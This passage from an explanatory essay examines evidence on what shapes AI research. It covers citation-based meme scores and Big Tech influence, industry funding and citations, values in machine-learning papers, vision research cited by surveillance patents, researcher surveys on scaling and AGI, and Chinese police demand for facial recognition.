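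Better tests don't necessarily send money to different approaches, however. LLMs at first did badly on Chollet's puzzle test, which might have encouraged people to try something else, but OpenAI responded by putting more computing power into an LLM. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies critical of benchmarks, cites an estimate that the company spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the test.

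## Tracing citations: whose ideas spread

A count of papers can show that a topic is growing, and citations offer clues about where researchers got the idea, because researchers cite the earlier work they relied on. If a phrase keeps turning up in papers that cite earlier papers containing it, the phrase may be passing from one paper to the next. Several groups have used these links to study whether ideas from large technology companies spread more readily than ideas from universities.

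### The meme score

Kuhn, Perc and Helbing (2014), in *Inheritance patterns in citation networks reveal scientific memes*, defined a scientific meme as a short piece of text that citing papers reproduce. Their meme score combines three quantities:

- the frequency, which is the share of all papers that contain the phrase
- the sticking factor, which is the share of papers containing the phrase among those that cite at least one paper with it
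- the sparking factor, which is the share of papers containing the phrase among those that cite no paper with it

The score is the frequency times the sticking factor, divided by the sparking factor. An ordinary word such as "the" is about equally common in both sets of papers, so its ratio of sticking to sparking is about 1. "Graphene" seldom appears in a paper that cites no graphene research, so its ratio is much higher.

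Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, illustrate the calculation with six papers. Papers 1, 2 and 3 contain the phrase, so its frequency is 3/6. Papers 2, 4 and 5 each cite a paper that contains it, but only paper 2 uses it, so the sticking factor is 1/3. Papers 1, 3 and 6 cite no such paper, yet 1 and 3 use the phrase, so the sparking factor is 2/3. The score is therefore

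3/6 × (1/3 ÷ 2/3) = 0.25.

This phrase spreads poorly. Papers that cited a paper containing it were half as likely to use it as papers that didn't, and it scores 0.25 only because half of all the papers use it.

Rare phrases can also score well by luck. To prevent this, Kuhn and his co-authors added three imaginary papers that contain every phrase and cite nothing, and three that contain no phrases and cite everything. In the six-paper example, this would reduce the ratio from 1/2 to 1/5 and the score to 0.1. It barely changes the score of a phrase that occurs in thousands of papers.

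They tested the score on nearly half a million physics papers. Two doctoral students with physics degrees agreed that 81% of the 150 top-scoring phrases were important physics concepts, compared with 25% of phrases picked at random. When the researchers shuffled the texts among papers of about the same date but kept the citation network unchanged, the number of phrases with any score fell from about 1.4 million to about 89,000. The score therefore detects a real connection between citations and words, but papers need not have copied the words from the papers they cite. A physicist who studies graphene cites papers on graphene and uses the word "graphene" because it is the subject of the research.

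### Contagious phrases in AI

Giziński and colleagues collected 557,681 papers whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "machine learning". They discarded those that lacked an identifier, citation records or affiliations, which left 166,455, none published after 2020. They defined Big Tech as technology firms that ranked among the 60 most valuable companies between 2016 and 2019. Their list has 17 firms, including Google, Microsoft, Tencent, Siemens and Samsung but not OpenAI, though elsewhere they give the number as 14.

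Almost 98% of the papers were academic, a category that includes government laboratories. About 0.5%, or roughly 830, came from Big Tech alone, and the rest had both academic and Big Tech affiliations.

Out of 1.7 million phrases, the researchers kept the 251 that scored above 0.25 and occurred at least 20 times. Machine learning experts then sorted these into categories. The largest category was medical terms, with 70 phrases, while names of algorithms had 20 and language processing had seven. Fifty phrases went into "Other" because they were meaningless or off-topic, including "paper", "results" and "art", a fragment of "state of the art".

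Giziński and colleagues consider a fifth a good result, and it's close to what Kuhn's group found in physics. But those 50 phrases make up about 81% of all occurrences of the top phrases. A very common word can make the list without spreading from paper to paper, because a word that appears in 30% of abstracts scores 0.3 even if citations have no effect on its use. At most three of the 50 can be that common, since all 50 together occur only about 131,000 times.

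A rare phrase can score high only through citations. Suppose 50 of the 166,455 papers mention diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. If 40 papers cite at least one of those 50, and ten of the 40 mention the disease themselves, the sticking factor is 25% and the score is about 0.31. Medical terms probably scored high because specialists in a disease cite one another and can hardly avoid naming it. These scores show that people kept working on these subjects, not that the rest of the field adopted medical ideas.

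### Two answers about Big Tech

Giziński and colleagues compared Big Tech with universities by calculating the sticking factor separately for each. In the six-paper example, suppose papers 1 and 3 come from Big Tech. Papers 2 and 5 cite them, and only paper 2 uses the phrase, so the phrase's sticking factor for Big Tech is 1/2. *Big Missing Data* (Araújo and Fontainha, 2017) had earlier split meme scores in a similar way to compare papers by men and women.

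The researchers found no statistically significant difference between academic and Big Tech papers when they compared all phrases with a sticking factor above zero. But when they compared the same phrase across groups, it spread best from Big Tech papers, next best from company papers in general, and worst from academic papers.

Both results can be true. Suppose academics write about glaucoma, pruning and attention, with sticking factors of 40%, 30% and 20%. Big Tech researchers write only about pruning and attention, with 35% and 25%. Each group averages 30%, but Big Tech scores higher on both shared phrases. Giziński and colleagues offer a similar explanation, pointing out that academics produce a much wider variety of phrases.

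Comparing the same phrase is the fairer test because it separates the spread of a subject from the influence of whoever writes about it. But two features of the method could make Big Tech look more influential than it is.

Leaving out zeros inflates the average sticking factor of groups whose work is cited by few papers. Suppose every paper that cites work containing a given phrase has a 10% chance of using the phrase, whoever wrote the cited work. If 1,000 papers cite academic work containing the phrase, its academic sticking factor will be close to 10%. If only five papers cite Big Tech work containing it, there is a 59% chance that none of them uses it, and the phrase is left out of the comparison. When at least one of the five does use it, its Big Tech sticking factor averages 24%. Giziński and colleagues left out zeros in their first comparison and don't say whether they did so in the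 second.

The second feature is that a citing paper counts for Big Tech if even one of the relevant papers it cites came from Big Tech. Suppose 100 specialist papers each cite 20 papers containing a phrase, and 80% of the specialist papers use the phrase themselves. Another 100 papers each cite just one paper containing it, and 10% of them use the phrase. If one in 100 of the cited papers comes from Big Tech, about 18 of the specialist papers will cite a Big Tech paper, but only one of the others will. The phrase then has a sticking factor of about 76% for Big Tech and 45% for academia, even though nobody paid attention to affiliations. The real bias may be much smaller, but nobody can estimate it from the published results.

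The paper's abstract reports only that contagious phrases seem equally distributed between the groups, and concludes that the notion of Big Tech domination "is oversimplified in the discourse". That conclusion doesn't follow from the equal averages, since these mix different subjects and the comparison of identical phrases points the other way. Other findings in the study support it better. Academics wrote nearly all the papers, and the most cited work came from academics and Big Tech researchers working together. Of these joint papers, 54% had no citations from other papers in the collection, compared with 61% of pure Big Tech papers and 65% of academic ones.

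Big Tech clearly didn't produce most of the ideas in AI research before 2021. It may have gotten more attention for the ideas it did publish, but this study is weak evidence of that. A study of phrases also can't test the complaint that a few companies control the computing power and the jobs.

### Papers that companies paid for

Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked at who paid for research instead of who employed its authors. They used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify funders. Their database didn't cover NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, so they replaced it with another conference.

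Despite the title, they counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry. They counted a paper that acknowledged no funder as unfunded, even if a company's employees wrote it as part of their jobs. The figures are therefore a minimum for industry's involvement.

Industry-funded papers rose from 4% of the total in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then dipped to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that companies were increasingly publishing outside conferences, as OpenAI did with its report on GPT-4. If so, the dip isn't evidence that companies had lost interest in research.

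The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for unfunded ones. The means were much higher, at 304, 171 and 49, because a few papers in each group received thousands of citations.

The study also reports that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. This more striking comparison is misleading because the method favours small groups, and the industry-funded group was by far the smallest. Gnewuch and colleagues took each group's h-index, the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each, and divided it by the number of papers in the group. A group of ten papers with ten citations each has an h-index of 10, so 100% of its papers would count as high-impact. A group of a hundred such papers also has an h-index of 10, so only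 10% would count.

They also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The usual way to find that share is to square the correlation, which gives only about 1.8%. By either figure, funding type doesn't account for most of the variation in citations.

Industry-funded papers tended to cite one another, but the preference was small. The share of their citations that went to other industry-funded papers was about two percentage points above the average for all three groups, and about three points above the share in the other two. Those two groups showed a stronger preference for citing their own group's papers. Between 2018 and 2022, the proportion of citations going to industry-funded work grew by 44% in papers with public or non-profit funding, slightly more than the 41% growth in industry-funded papers. Interest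 in company research was therefore growing outside industry too, and "insular", the word in the paper's title, describes universities at least as well.

All these data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has later figures, but only for the 100 most cited AI publications of each year. Of these, 17 came from industry alone in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only six in 2024, although industry's share of notable new models kept growing. A company that releases a model without a conventional paper can change what thousands of researchers work on yet hardly appear in a citation count. The 2024 figure may also change, because recent papers have had little time to collect citations.

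### Whether affiliation is the cause

A paper from Google might attract citations because people notice the company's name. It might also describe a better method, come from a more experienced team, or report an experiment that nobody else could afford.

Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate some of these explanations in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*. Among papers published in 2015, those by industry teams were 74% more likely than those by academic teams to be in the most-cited tenth. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to about 149,000 conference papers to compare citations three years after publication. Assuming that the model used natural logarithms, industry papers had about 30% more citations than academic ones before any adjustment, and about 20% more after allowing for team size, subfield, and the authors' experience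 and past citations.

The remaining 20% may not be the effect of a company's name, because the model didn't account for a paper's quality or the computing power behind it. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that access to more computing power appears to bring more citations, though it doesn't guarantee them. If that explains the gap, a university with the same computing power would do as well as a company. But the model could also understate the effect of working at a company, because it adjusts for researchers' past citations, which working there may already have increased.

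Comparing the same researchers' citations before and after they join a company would help. But a company may hire people just as their work is becoming well known, in which case their citations would have risen wherever they worked.

Liang and colleagues also measured novelty by how unusually each paper combined earlier work in its references. Academic teams scored higher, with a median in 2020 that was 2.8 times that of industry teams. In many fields, unusual papers eventually match or overtake conventional ones in citations, but academic AI papers did not. One explanation the researchers consider is that AI moves so fast that a paper nobody notices at once is soon out of date.

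This gives some indirect support to the route claim, that the field neglects alternatives to the dominant approach. Universities were trying less conventional combinations of ideas, and other researchers took less notice of their work. But an unusual set of references can reflect an original idea or just an odd mixture. One of the study's examples of a highly unusual paper used an established statistical method with neural networks to read chest X-rays, and that is not an alternative route to general intelligence.

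Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, compared language-processing papers from 2000 to 2022 and found that academic and industry research grew more alike, particularly after major changes in technology. Universities might have been following companies, or both might have been responding to the same results. When both use the same terms, finding one of those terms in a paper that cites Google is weak evidence that the idea came from Google.

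### A copied phrase and a copied idea

Researchers can copy a phrase without the idea behind it. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer was titled "Attention Is All You Need". Alyakin (2025), in *"All You Need" is Not All You Need for a Paper Title*, found 717 papers with "All You Need" in their titles, 200 of them from 2025. Only three were older than the transformer paper. The phrase is a very successful meme by Dawkins's standards, since people have copied it accurately and often for years.

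But the papers have little else in common. Twenty-eight of the titles again name attention as all you need, while others replace it with memory, diversity or microscopy. One of the earliest imitations was called "CNN Is All You Need", after a different kind of neural network. Someone who counted the phrase as a sign of the transformer's influence would count a paper promoting an alternative as support for the transformer.

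Citations are similarly ambiguous. Gnewuch and colleagues mention the many citations of PyTorch, a software library that Meta created for building neural networks. Researchers who cite it are saying which tool they used, and they may disagree with Meta's views on AI. The tool may still affect which problems they choose, because it makes some experiments much easier than others. Hooker made a similar argument about hardware.

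Ideas also spread without the phrases that researchers use to track them. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged that they tracked only fixed strings of words, and Giziński and colleagues acknowledged that they could miss an idea that goes by several names. If half of the researchers who adopt a method call it a "convolutional network" and the other half call it a "CNN", counting either name alone will understate how widely the method spread.

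Counts of citations or of mentions in abstracts can miss the most successful ideas. Nearly everyone who trains a neural network uses back-propagation, but few now mention it in an abstract or cite the 1986 paper that made it popular.

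## What researchers write that they value and say they believe

Citations show whose work researchers used, but not why they chose their problems. Researchers usually give their reasons in a paper's introduction, though they write it to persuade reviewers and may leave out a sponsor's wishes or their own ambitions. Researchers answering a survey have no reviewers to persuade, but those who respond may not be representative.

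### The merits that influential papers claim

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues looked for the values in 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They defined a value as any property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, such as speed in an antelope.

They began with a list of ethical principles and user rights, then went through ten papers together and added other values until everyone agreed. They then read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of all 100 papers sentence by sentence, and noted every value that a sentence presented as a merit. For example, they counted a claim that a new method outperforms older ones towards performance. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

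The most common value was performance, which appeared in 96% of papers, followed by generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. In 68% of papers the authors named no social need for the work, and in another 17% they named one without explaining the connection. Only 4% included a rigorous case for how the work met a social need. Two papers mentioned possible harm, and only one discussed it.

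Pairs of readers coded 40% of the papers separately and agreed on 87% of their decisions about values. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because most values are absent from most sentences. If two people each ticked a value at random in 10% of sentences, they would still agree 82% of the time. On a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the readers scored 0.45 for values, 0.60 for social need and 0.79 for harm. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), gives somewhat different counts for the same papers, with performance at 87% and no mention of social need at 71%. The broad pattern holds in both sets of counts, though the exact percentages depend on the coding.

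It is harder to say whether the pattern is a fault. Birhane and colleagues did not code papers from other fields, so their study can't show whether machine learning is unusual. As Nelson pointed out, authors also can't foresee every use of basic research. DARPA's demand for practical justifications in the 1970s hurt work with general aims.

Two of the leading values, generalisation and efficiency, bear on the dispute about general AI. Generalisation can mean that a method works on new examples of the same task or on many tasks. Birhane and colleagues worry that valuing generalisation encourages researchers to seek one model for everything. But most researchers who praised it in 2008 were not trying to build a general intelligence, so the 89% is weak evidence against the complaint that the field neglected that aim. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency also valued needing few resources.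 More often, researchers wanted efficient methods so that they could use larger models or more data. The papers therefore showed a preference for scale before OpenAI published its scaling laws.

### Whether companies brought these values

The share of the influential papers with at least one company author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. The share with a company author or company funding rose from 45% to 79%, almost level with the 81% that had ties to universities. Birhane and colleagues say this is consistent with a field whose values concentrate power in large firms, since firms with the most data and computing power can most easily achieve the best performance.

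The study can't show that companies caused the emphasis on performance, and one of its figures suggests they didn't. At most four of the 100 papers failed to mention performance. If about half the papers came from 2008–09, at least nine in ten of those early papers must have valued it, at a time when fewer than half had any tie to a company. Companies may have joined a field where researchers already judged their work in a way that suited companies. The shared tests that DARPA introduced in the 1980s are a more likely origin of the emphasis.

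These findings describe an earlier period. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, so the finding that 98% of papers didn't mention harm no longer applies to the conference. But authors can meet this requirement by adding a paragraph at the end of a paper, without choosing a different project.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extended the approach to many more areas of computer science and tracked values over time. It used a new list of values, software in place of human readers, and abstracts alone, so it isn't a replication. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic coding and found that it favoured values that are easy to spot. The later study left for future work whether values vary with funding, a comparison needed to test the profit claim.

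### From vision papers to surveillance patents

Readers can't tell from a paper's introduction what other people will do with the research. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) therefore linked more than 19,000 papers published at the leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020 to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. *Nature* published a later version in 2025.

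The researchers read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely to see what kind of data each technology extracted. According to the press notice from Nature Asia, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. In the 2023 version, 35% of the papers targeted a part of the body, most often the face, and 36% targeted the whole body, for example of people walking or shopping. Another 18% dealt with places such as homes, offices and roads. 1% of the papers and patents dealt purely with non-human data, and most of the rest used general words such as "images" or "objects".

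These categories are much broader than surveillance. One paper in the sample described dividing a scene into objects and illustrated this with a picture of an office, and the researchers counted it as extracting human data. A program that makes a car brake for pedestrians would count too. Scimex's press notice about the study, *Big Brother IS watching you!*, has the subtitle "Most computer-vision research is for spying on people", which the hand-coded sample doesn't support.

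Kalluri and colleagues searched all the patents in the collection for words that indicate surveillance. They classed the more than 11,000 patents that contained at least one such word as surveillance patents. The number of papers these patents cited rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

Most of that rise reflects growth in patenting. Patents of any kind cited 664 papers from the 1990s and 2,327 from the 2010s, 3.5 times as many. The share of those papers that a surveillance patent cited rose from 50% to 79%, a factor of 1.6. Multiplied together, the two increases give a rise of about 5.5 times.

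Even the rise in the share is hard to interpret, because one surveillance patent is enough to put a paper in the count. About 48% of the patents contained an indicator word. If each citing patent independently had that chance of containing one, 48% of papers with one citing patent would count, as would 73% of papers with two. The share would therefore rise if newer papers had more citing patents each, even if the patents were no more concerned with surveillance than before. However, older papers have had more time to be cited, which would work in the opposite direction.

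Kalluri and colleagues argue that they relied on uses that authors themselves reported, so nobody can dismiss these uses as unforeseen. This is a good answer for a paper whose authors recommend their method for monitoring crowds, but not for the fivefold rise, which depends on words in patents that other people may have written years later. Lawyers often list every use they can think of so that a patent covers more, and a patent may cite a paper only as background. So a link shows that somebody who mentioned surveillance, or a patent examiner, knew of the paper. It doesn't show that anyone built the product, or that the paper's authors had surveillance in mind when they chose the topic.

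The researchers also found that authors often obscured the fact that their work involved people, for instance by calling them "objects". Some authors may have wanted to avoid awkward questions, but "object" is also the ordinary technical word for anything a vision program detects, and a student could pick it up without meaning to hide anything. Either way, the habit makes it easier to work on tracking people without thinking about them.

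The study supports a modest version of the profit claim, since vision researchers have concentrated on data about people, which many companies and governments want. Police purchase records are better evidence of demand than the wording of a patent.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

Researchers may also work on what the field rewards without agreeing with its priorities. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of natural language processing (NLP) researchers conducted in May and June 2022. The survey asked for their opinions on about 30 statements, then asked them to predict how many colleagues would agree with each one.

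| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important language problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should draw more on relevant disciplines such as linguistics | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

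Respondents misjudged support for the first statement more than for any other in the survey, expecting almost three times as much as it received. The statement allowed for any computing power and data that might exist this century.

The sample was small and probably unrepresentative. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had published at least two papers at the main computational linguistics venues in the previous three years. The researchers analysed only the answers from these 327, about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and 73% of respondents worked in universities. More than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter.

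If believers in scaling were less likely to reply, the predictions may have been closer to the field's actual views than the answers were. Opinions did differ by employer, with 82% of academics but only 58% of people in industry saying that private firms had too much influence. But an imbalance in who replied can't explain the whole gap between answers and predictions. Even among respondents in industry, 68% wanted more use of other disciplines, well above the 53% that people predicted for the whole field.

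The predictions in the table are also all nearer to 50% than the larger gaps in opinion would suggest. Respondents chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the researchers used the midpoints, so random choices would have averaged 50% for every statement. Many respondents may therefore have had no idea what their colleagues thought, and the 47% may not show that they were sure half of their colleagues believed in scaling. Respondents who felt completely confident made the largest errors.

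### How a false belief about colleagues can sustain a fashion

Merely being unsure what their colleagues think can affect what researchers work on. Michael et al. give the example of a young researcher who avoids an important topic for fear that reviewers won't value it.

Suppose three reviewers judge a paper on an alternative to scaling, and the conference rejects it if at least two object. Suppose also that reviewers object if and only if they think scaling is enough. If 17% of reviewers think so, the chance of rejection is about 8%. An author who believes the figure is 47% will expect about a 46% chance of rejection, and may sensibly decide to write about LLMs instead. When enough authors do this, few papers on alternatives appear, which seems to confirm that few researchers believe in them.

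Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Most people privately doubt that the popular choice is better, whereas in an information cascade they come to believe it. A field could therefore abandon the fashion as soon as its members learned one another's opinions, without any new evidence about the methods.

The survey doesn't show that this happened, because it measured opinions and nobody checked whether those opinions had led respondents to drop projects. Michael and colleagues suggest a simpler reason why so little work draws on linguistics even though 82% want more of it: few people know how to get useful results that way. It is also easier to want others to do such work than to do it.

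In 2022 most respondents thought the field paid too much attention to scale, yet by 2025 the number of language-model papers at five leading conferences had grown more than tenfold. Some of the doubters must have changed their minds after using ChatGPT. Others may have kept their doubts but moved to language models for the jobs, and many of the later papers came from people outside the survey's population. Asking the original respondents the same questions again would help to separate these groups.

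Half of the respondents thought that important language problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar or word meanings, and 51% thought some would require other strong assumptions designed by experts. LLMs have since become good at translation, conversation and programming without either. Both claims are now much less plausible, but a single important exception could still make either one true. The 17% who expected scaling to suffice came closer to predicting what happened, though laboratories also changed how they trained models. The 57% who saw recent progress as a significant step towards AGI also look right.

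In a forecast that is still open, 61% of the survey's respondents expected at least one of the five most cited systems of 2030 to take clear inspiration from the past 50 years of research in linguistics or cognitive science.

### Doubts that scaling leads to AGI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran the survey in which 76% of researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, as part of a study of the field's future (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds of the 475 responses came from academics and 19% from corporate researchers, and 53% came from North America. The study's introduction gives no response rate.

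Respondents also chose which subjects to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If a third of respondents answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would represent about 120 people. The people who chose the AGI questions had presumably thought about AGI more than most, but they may also have held stronger opinions.

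Fortune (2025) contrasted the result with predictions from company heads, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. Optimistic predictions help company heads raise money. Academics have less at stake in a funding round, but those whose methods are no longer popular may be too quick to expect the currently popular method to fail.

Nobody can yet judge whether the 76% are right, because there is no accepted test for AGI. The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. Someone who counted the later growth of reinforcement learning as a new approach could have been right to doubt scaling, even if AGI arrived the next year.

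In the same survey, 61.8% of respondents who answered the questions on reasoning thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned at a human level. That view now looks less plausible, because models based on neural networks have since found proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Symbolic proof checkers were used to verify some of these proofs, but not to find them.

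Researchers' forecasts can depend more on how a question is worded than on their opinions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, about 15% of those they had contacted. When they asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked other respondents the same question about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first, but it was 69 years later. A year earlier, the forecast for tasks had been 2060. Surveys like these are better evidence that researchers disagree, and of how quickly they revise their views, than of when AGI will arrive.

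### Whether AGI should be the field's goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that having AGI as the goal makes it harder to choose good research. Goertzel had almost the opposite complaint, that general intelligence received too little attention.

Their first objection is that AGI has no agreed definition. One of the paper's co-authors, Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, counted several definitions in a single conversation between a journalist and a former White House adviser, ranging from "extraordinarily capable" systems to ones that can do almost any cognitive task. Without an agreed definition, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say, researchers can present nearly any result as progress, and no experiment can prove them wrong.

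They similarly argue that "general" can describe different achievements, such as handling many tasks, coping with unfamiliar data, or accepting both text and pictures. They say developers take on a "generality debt" when they put off deciding what a system is for by promising that it will do everything. Engineers then can't test the system properly, because nobody has specified the conditions under which it has to work.

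Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also question who chooses the goal. They cite press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. That definition turns a scientific aim into a commercial one and gives no weight to people who can't pay. They add that work on AGI needs so much computing power that a few companies can set its direction, while experts in other subjects and the communities that AI will affect have little say.

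They recommend more specific goals, a wider range of goals and methods, and more people involved in choosing them. They would spread money and computing power more evenly among approaches. If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose that it be to support and benefit human beings.

Defenders of AGI can accept many of these criticisms and try to improve the definition. Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which rates systems by how well they perform and the range of tasks they can do. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work might avoid some of the problems they describe. But they reply that people want AGI as a goal largely because it unites the field behind one vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue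 that the term now carries too much hype for a careful definition to fix.

But a contested word can still guide useful research. Doctors disagree about what health is, yet medicine has advanced by measuring particular things such as survival and pain. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves compare intelligence to health, because both concepts depend on people's values. Their alternative goal of benefiting people is no clearer than intelligence, since people disagree about it at least as much. They answer, correctly, that there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of particular users. But this supports setting specific tests under a broad goal, which researchers could also do with AGI.

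The historical evidence for the proposal is mixed. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite researchers' decades-long neglect of deep learning as an example of how a field can adopt the wrong priorities. But for much of that time most of the field was working on specific problems, so specific goals alone evidently don't protect unpopular methods. DeepMind and OpenAI, which were aiming at AGI, also paid for much of the work showing how capable neural networks could become.

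A shared goal also doesn't force everyone to take the same route, as LeCun's and Goertzel's objections to LLMs show, so a funder could keep the aim and still pay for several approaches. Salvaggio cites the AAAI survey in support of dropping the aim, because 77% of respondents prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI. But someone could want AGI and also want its developers to wait until the risks were acceptable.

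In practice, the disagreement is about how to help people whom markets serve badly, such as poor farmers who speak a little-used language. A funder who adopted the specific goals that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues favour would pay for an AI adviser for these farmers now, whereas a supporter of AGI would expect a general system to do the job later. Researchers can already test part of that expectation by comparing the best general-purpose models with a specialised tool on questions that such farmers ask, in their own language.

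## Natural experiments: whether money and state demand change what is built

Topics that get more money usually produce more research, but this correlation is weak evidence that the money changed what researchers did. Babina, He and colleagues give two reasons in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*: strong researchers win more grants and would have produced more anyway, and promising fields attract funders and researchers at the same time. A natural experiment uses a change in funding that was unrelated to the researchers' strength or the field's promise. Suppose a budget dispute halves one group of laboratories' funding but leaves a similar group's unchanged. If the first group's output falls from 20 papers to 15 while the second's rises from 20 to 24, the cut probably reduced the first group's output by nine papers, the gap between 15 and 24. That estimate assumes that the two groups' output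 would have changed by the same amount without the cut, which nobody can check directly.

### Unrest and police purchases in China

Patents that cite computer-vision papers can't show whether demand for surveillance caused any of the research. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests for a causal effect in China, where the police are a large customer for facial recognition. It examines whether political unrest led local police to buy more of this technology, and whether those sales then led firms to develop more software. Unrest is useful for this test because a protest gives the police a reason to buy even if the technology hasn't improved.

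The researchers used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with nearly three million government contracts and with the software that 7,837 facial-recognition firms had registered with the authorities.

When a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) had 18 extra episodes of unrest, police purchases rose by roughly 0.7 of a contract in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. In standard deviations, a measure of how much something typically varies, unrest rose by one and purchases by 0.20. The average prefecture had only 2.4 episodes a quarter, so these figures describe the response to a severe outbreak.

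Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then subsided, as one would expect if the police were reacting to it. A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for its police, so Beraja and colleagues adjusted for local income, population and tax revenue. The adjustment made little difference.

The researchers also used the weather to estimate the effect of unrest. On a day with protests elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city protest, and it is unlikely to affect police budgets in any other way. Unrest predicted from the weather had a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. However, the method divides the data at random, and the result depends on the division. Over 100 random divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the estimate made without the weather. The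 evidence that unrest increased purchases is therefore stronger than the evidence for the larger estimate.

The technology also seems to have curbed unrest, as the police wanted. Where they had bought one standard deviation more of it, weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no detectable difference.

### What the contracts did to software

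Beraja and colleagues then followed firms before and after their first police contract from a prefecture where unrest was above the median in the quarter before the contract. Two years after the contract, a firm had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers, three or four were for governments, and the rest had no clear customer. When they instead chose the contracts using unrest predicted from the weather, they found about nine extra products, nearly four of them commercial.

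The main threat to this inference is that the police choose their suppliers and may have picked firms that were about to grow anyway. Before the contracts, the winners' rate of software releases had not been growing faster than other firms', which counts against the simplest version of this worry. But a firm might win a contract because its new products are nearly ready, which would not show up in its past releases.

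The researchers also compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in equally restless places. Over two years, the police contracts led to 9.8 more products than the others. When the researchers adjusted for the size of the firm and the value of the contract, the difference fell to 4.0 and was no longer statistically significant. The version that used the weather gave a difference of 4.1, which was significant. Beraja and colleagues note that this adjustment may go too far, since a bigger contract is one way police demand helps a firm. If they are right, much of the extra software came from the money.

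They also report that winning a police contract made a firm 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. But they found that only 1% of firms with such contracts exported between 2014 and 2021, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. The estimate gives extra weight to firms with many subsidiaries, which may explain the gap, and it probably doesn't describe a typical firm.

Contract winners could have grown at their rivals' expense, for example by hiring away their engineers. The researchers found no sign of this among facial-recognition firms without contracts. Those based in places with unrest had released about 24 more products two years later, more than twice the contract winners' gain. A police contract is unlikely to help other firms more than the winner, so something else about these places, such as rapid growth, may explain the increase. This is less of a problem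 for the main result because most contract winners were based outside the place that hired them.

Police demand therefore probably increased the amount of work on facial recognition. Showing that it changed the direction of AI research would also require knowing what happened to other kinds of AI. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell, because they had data only on facial-recognition firms. Their data wouldn't show, for example, whether the contracts drew engineers away from translation or medical imaging.

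### Money or data

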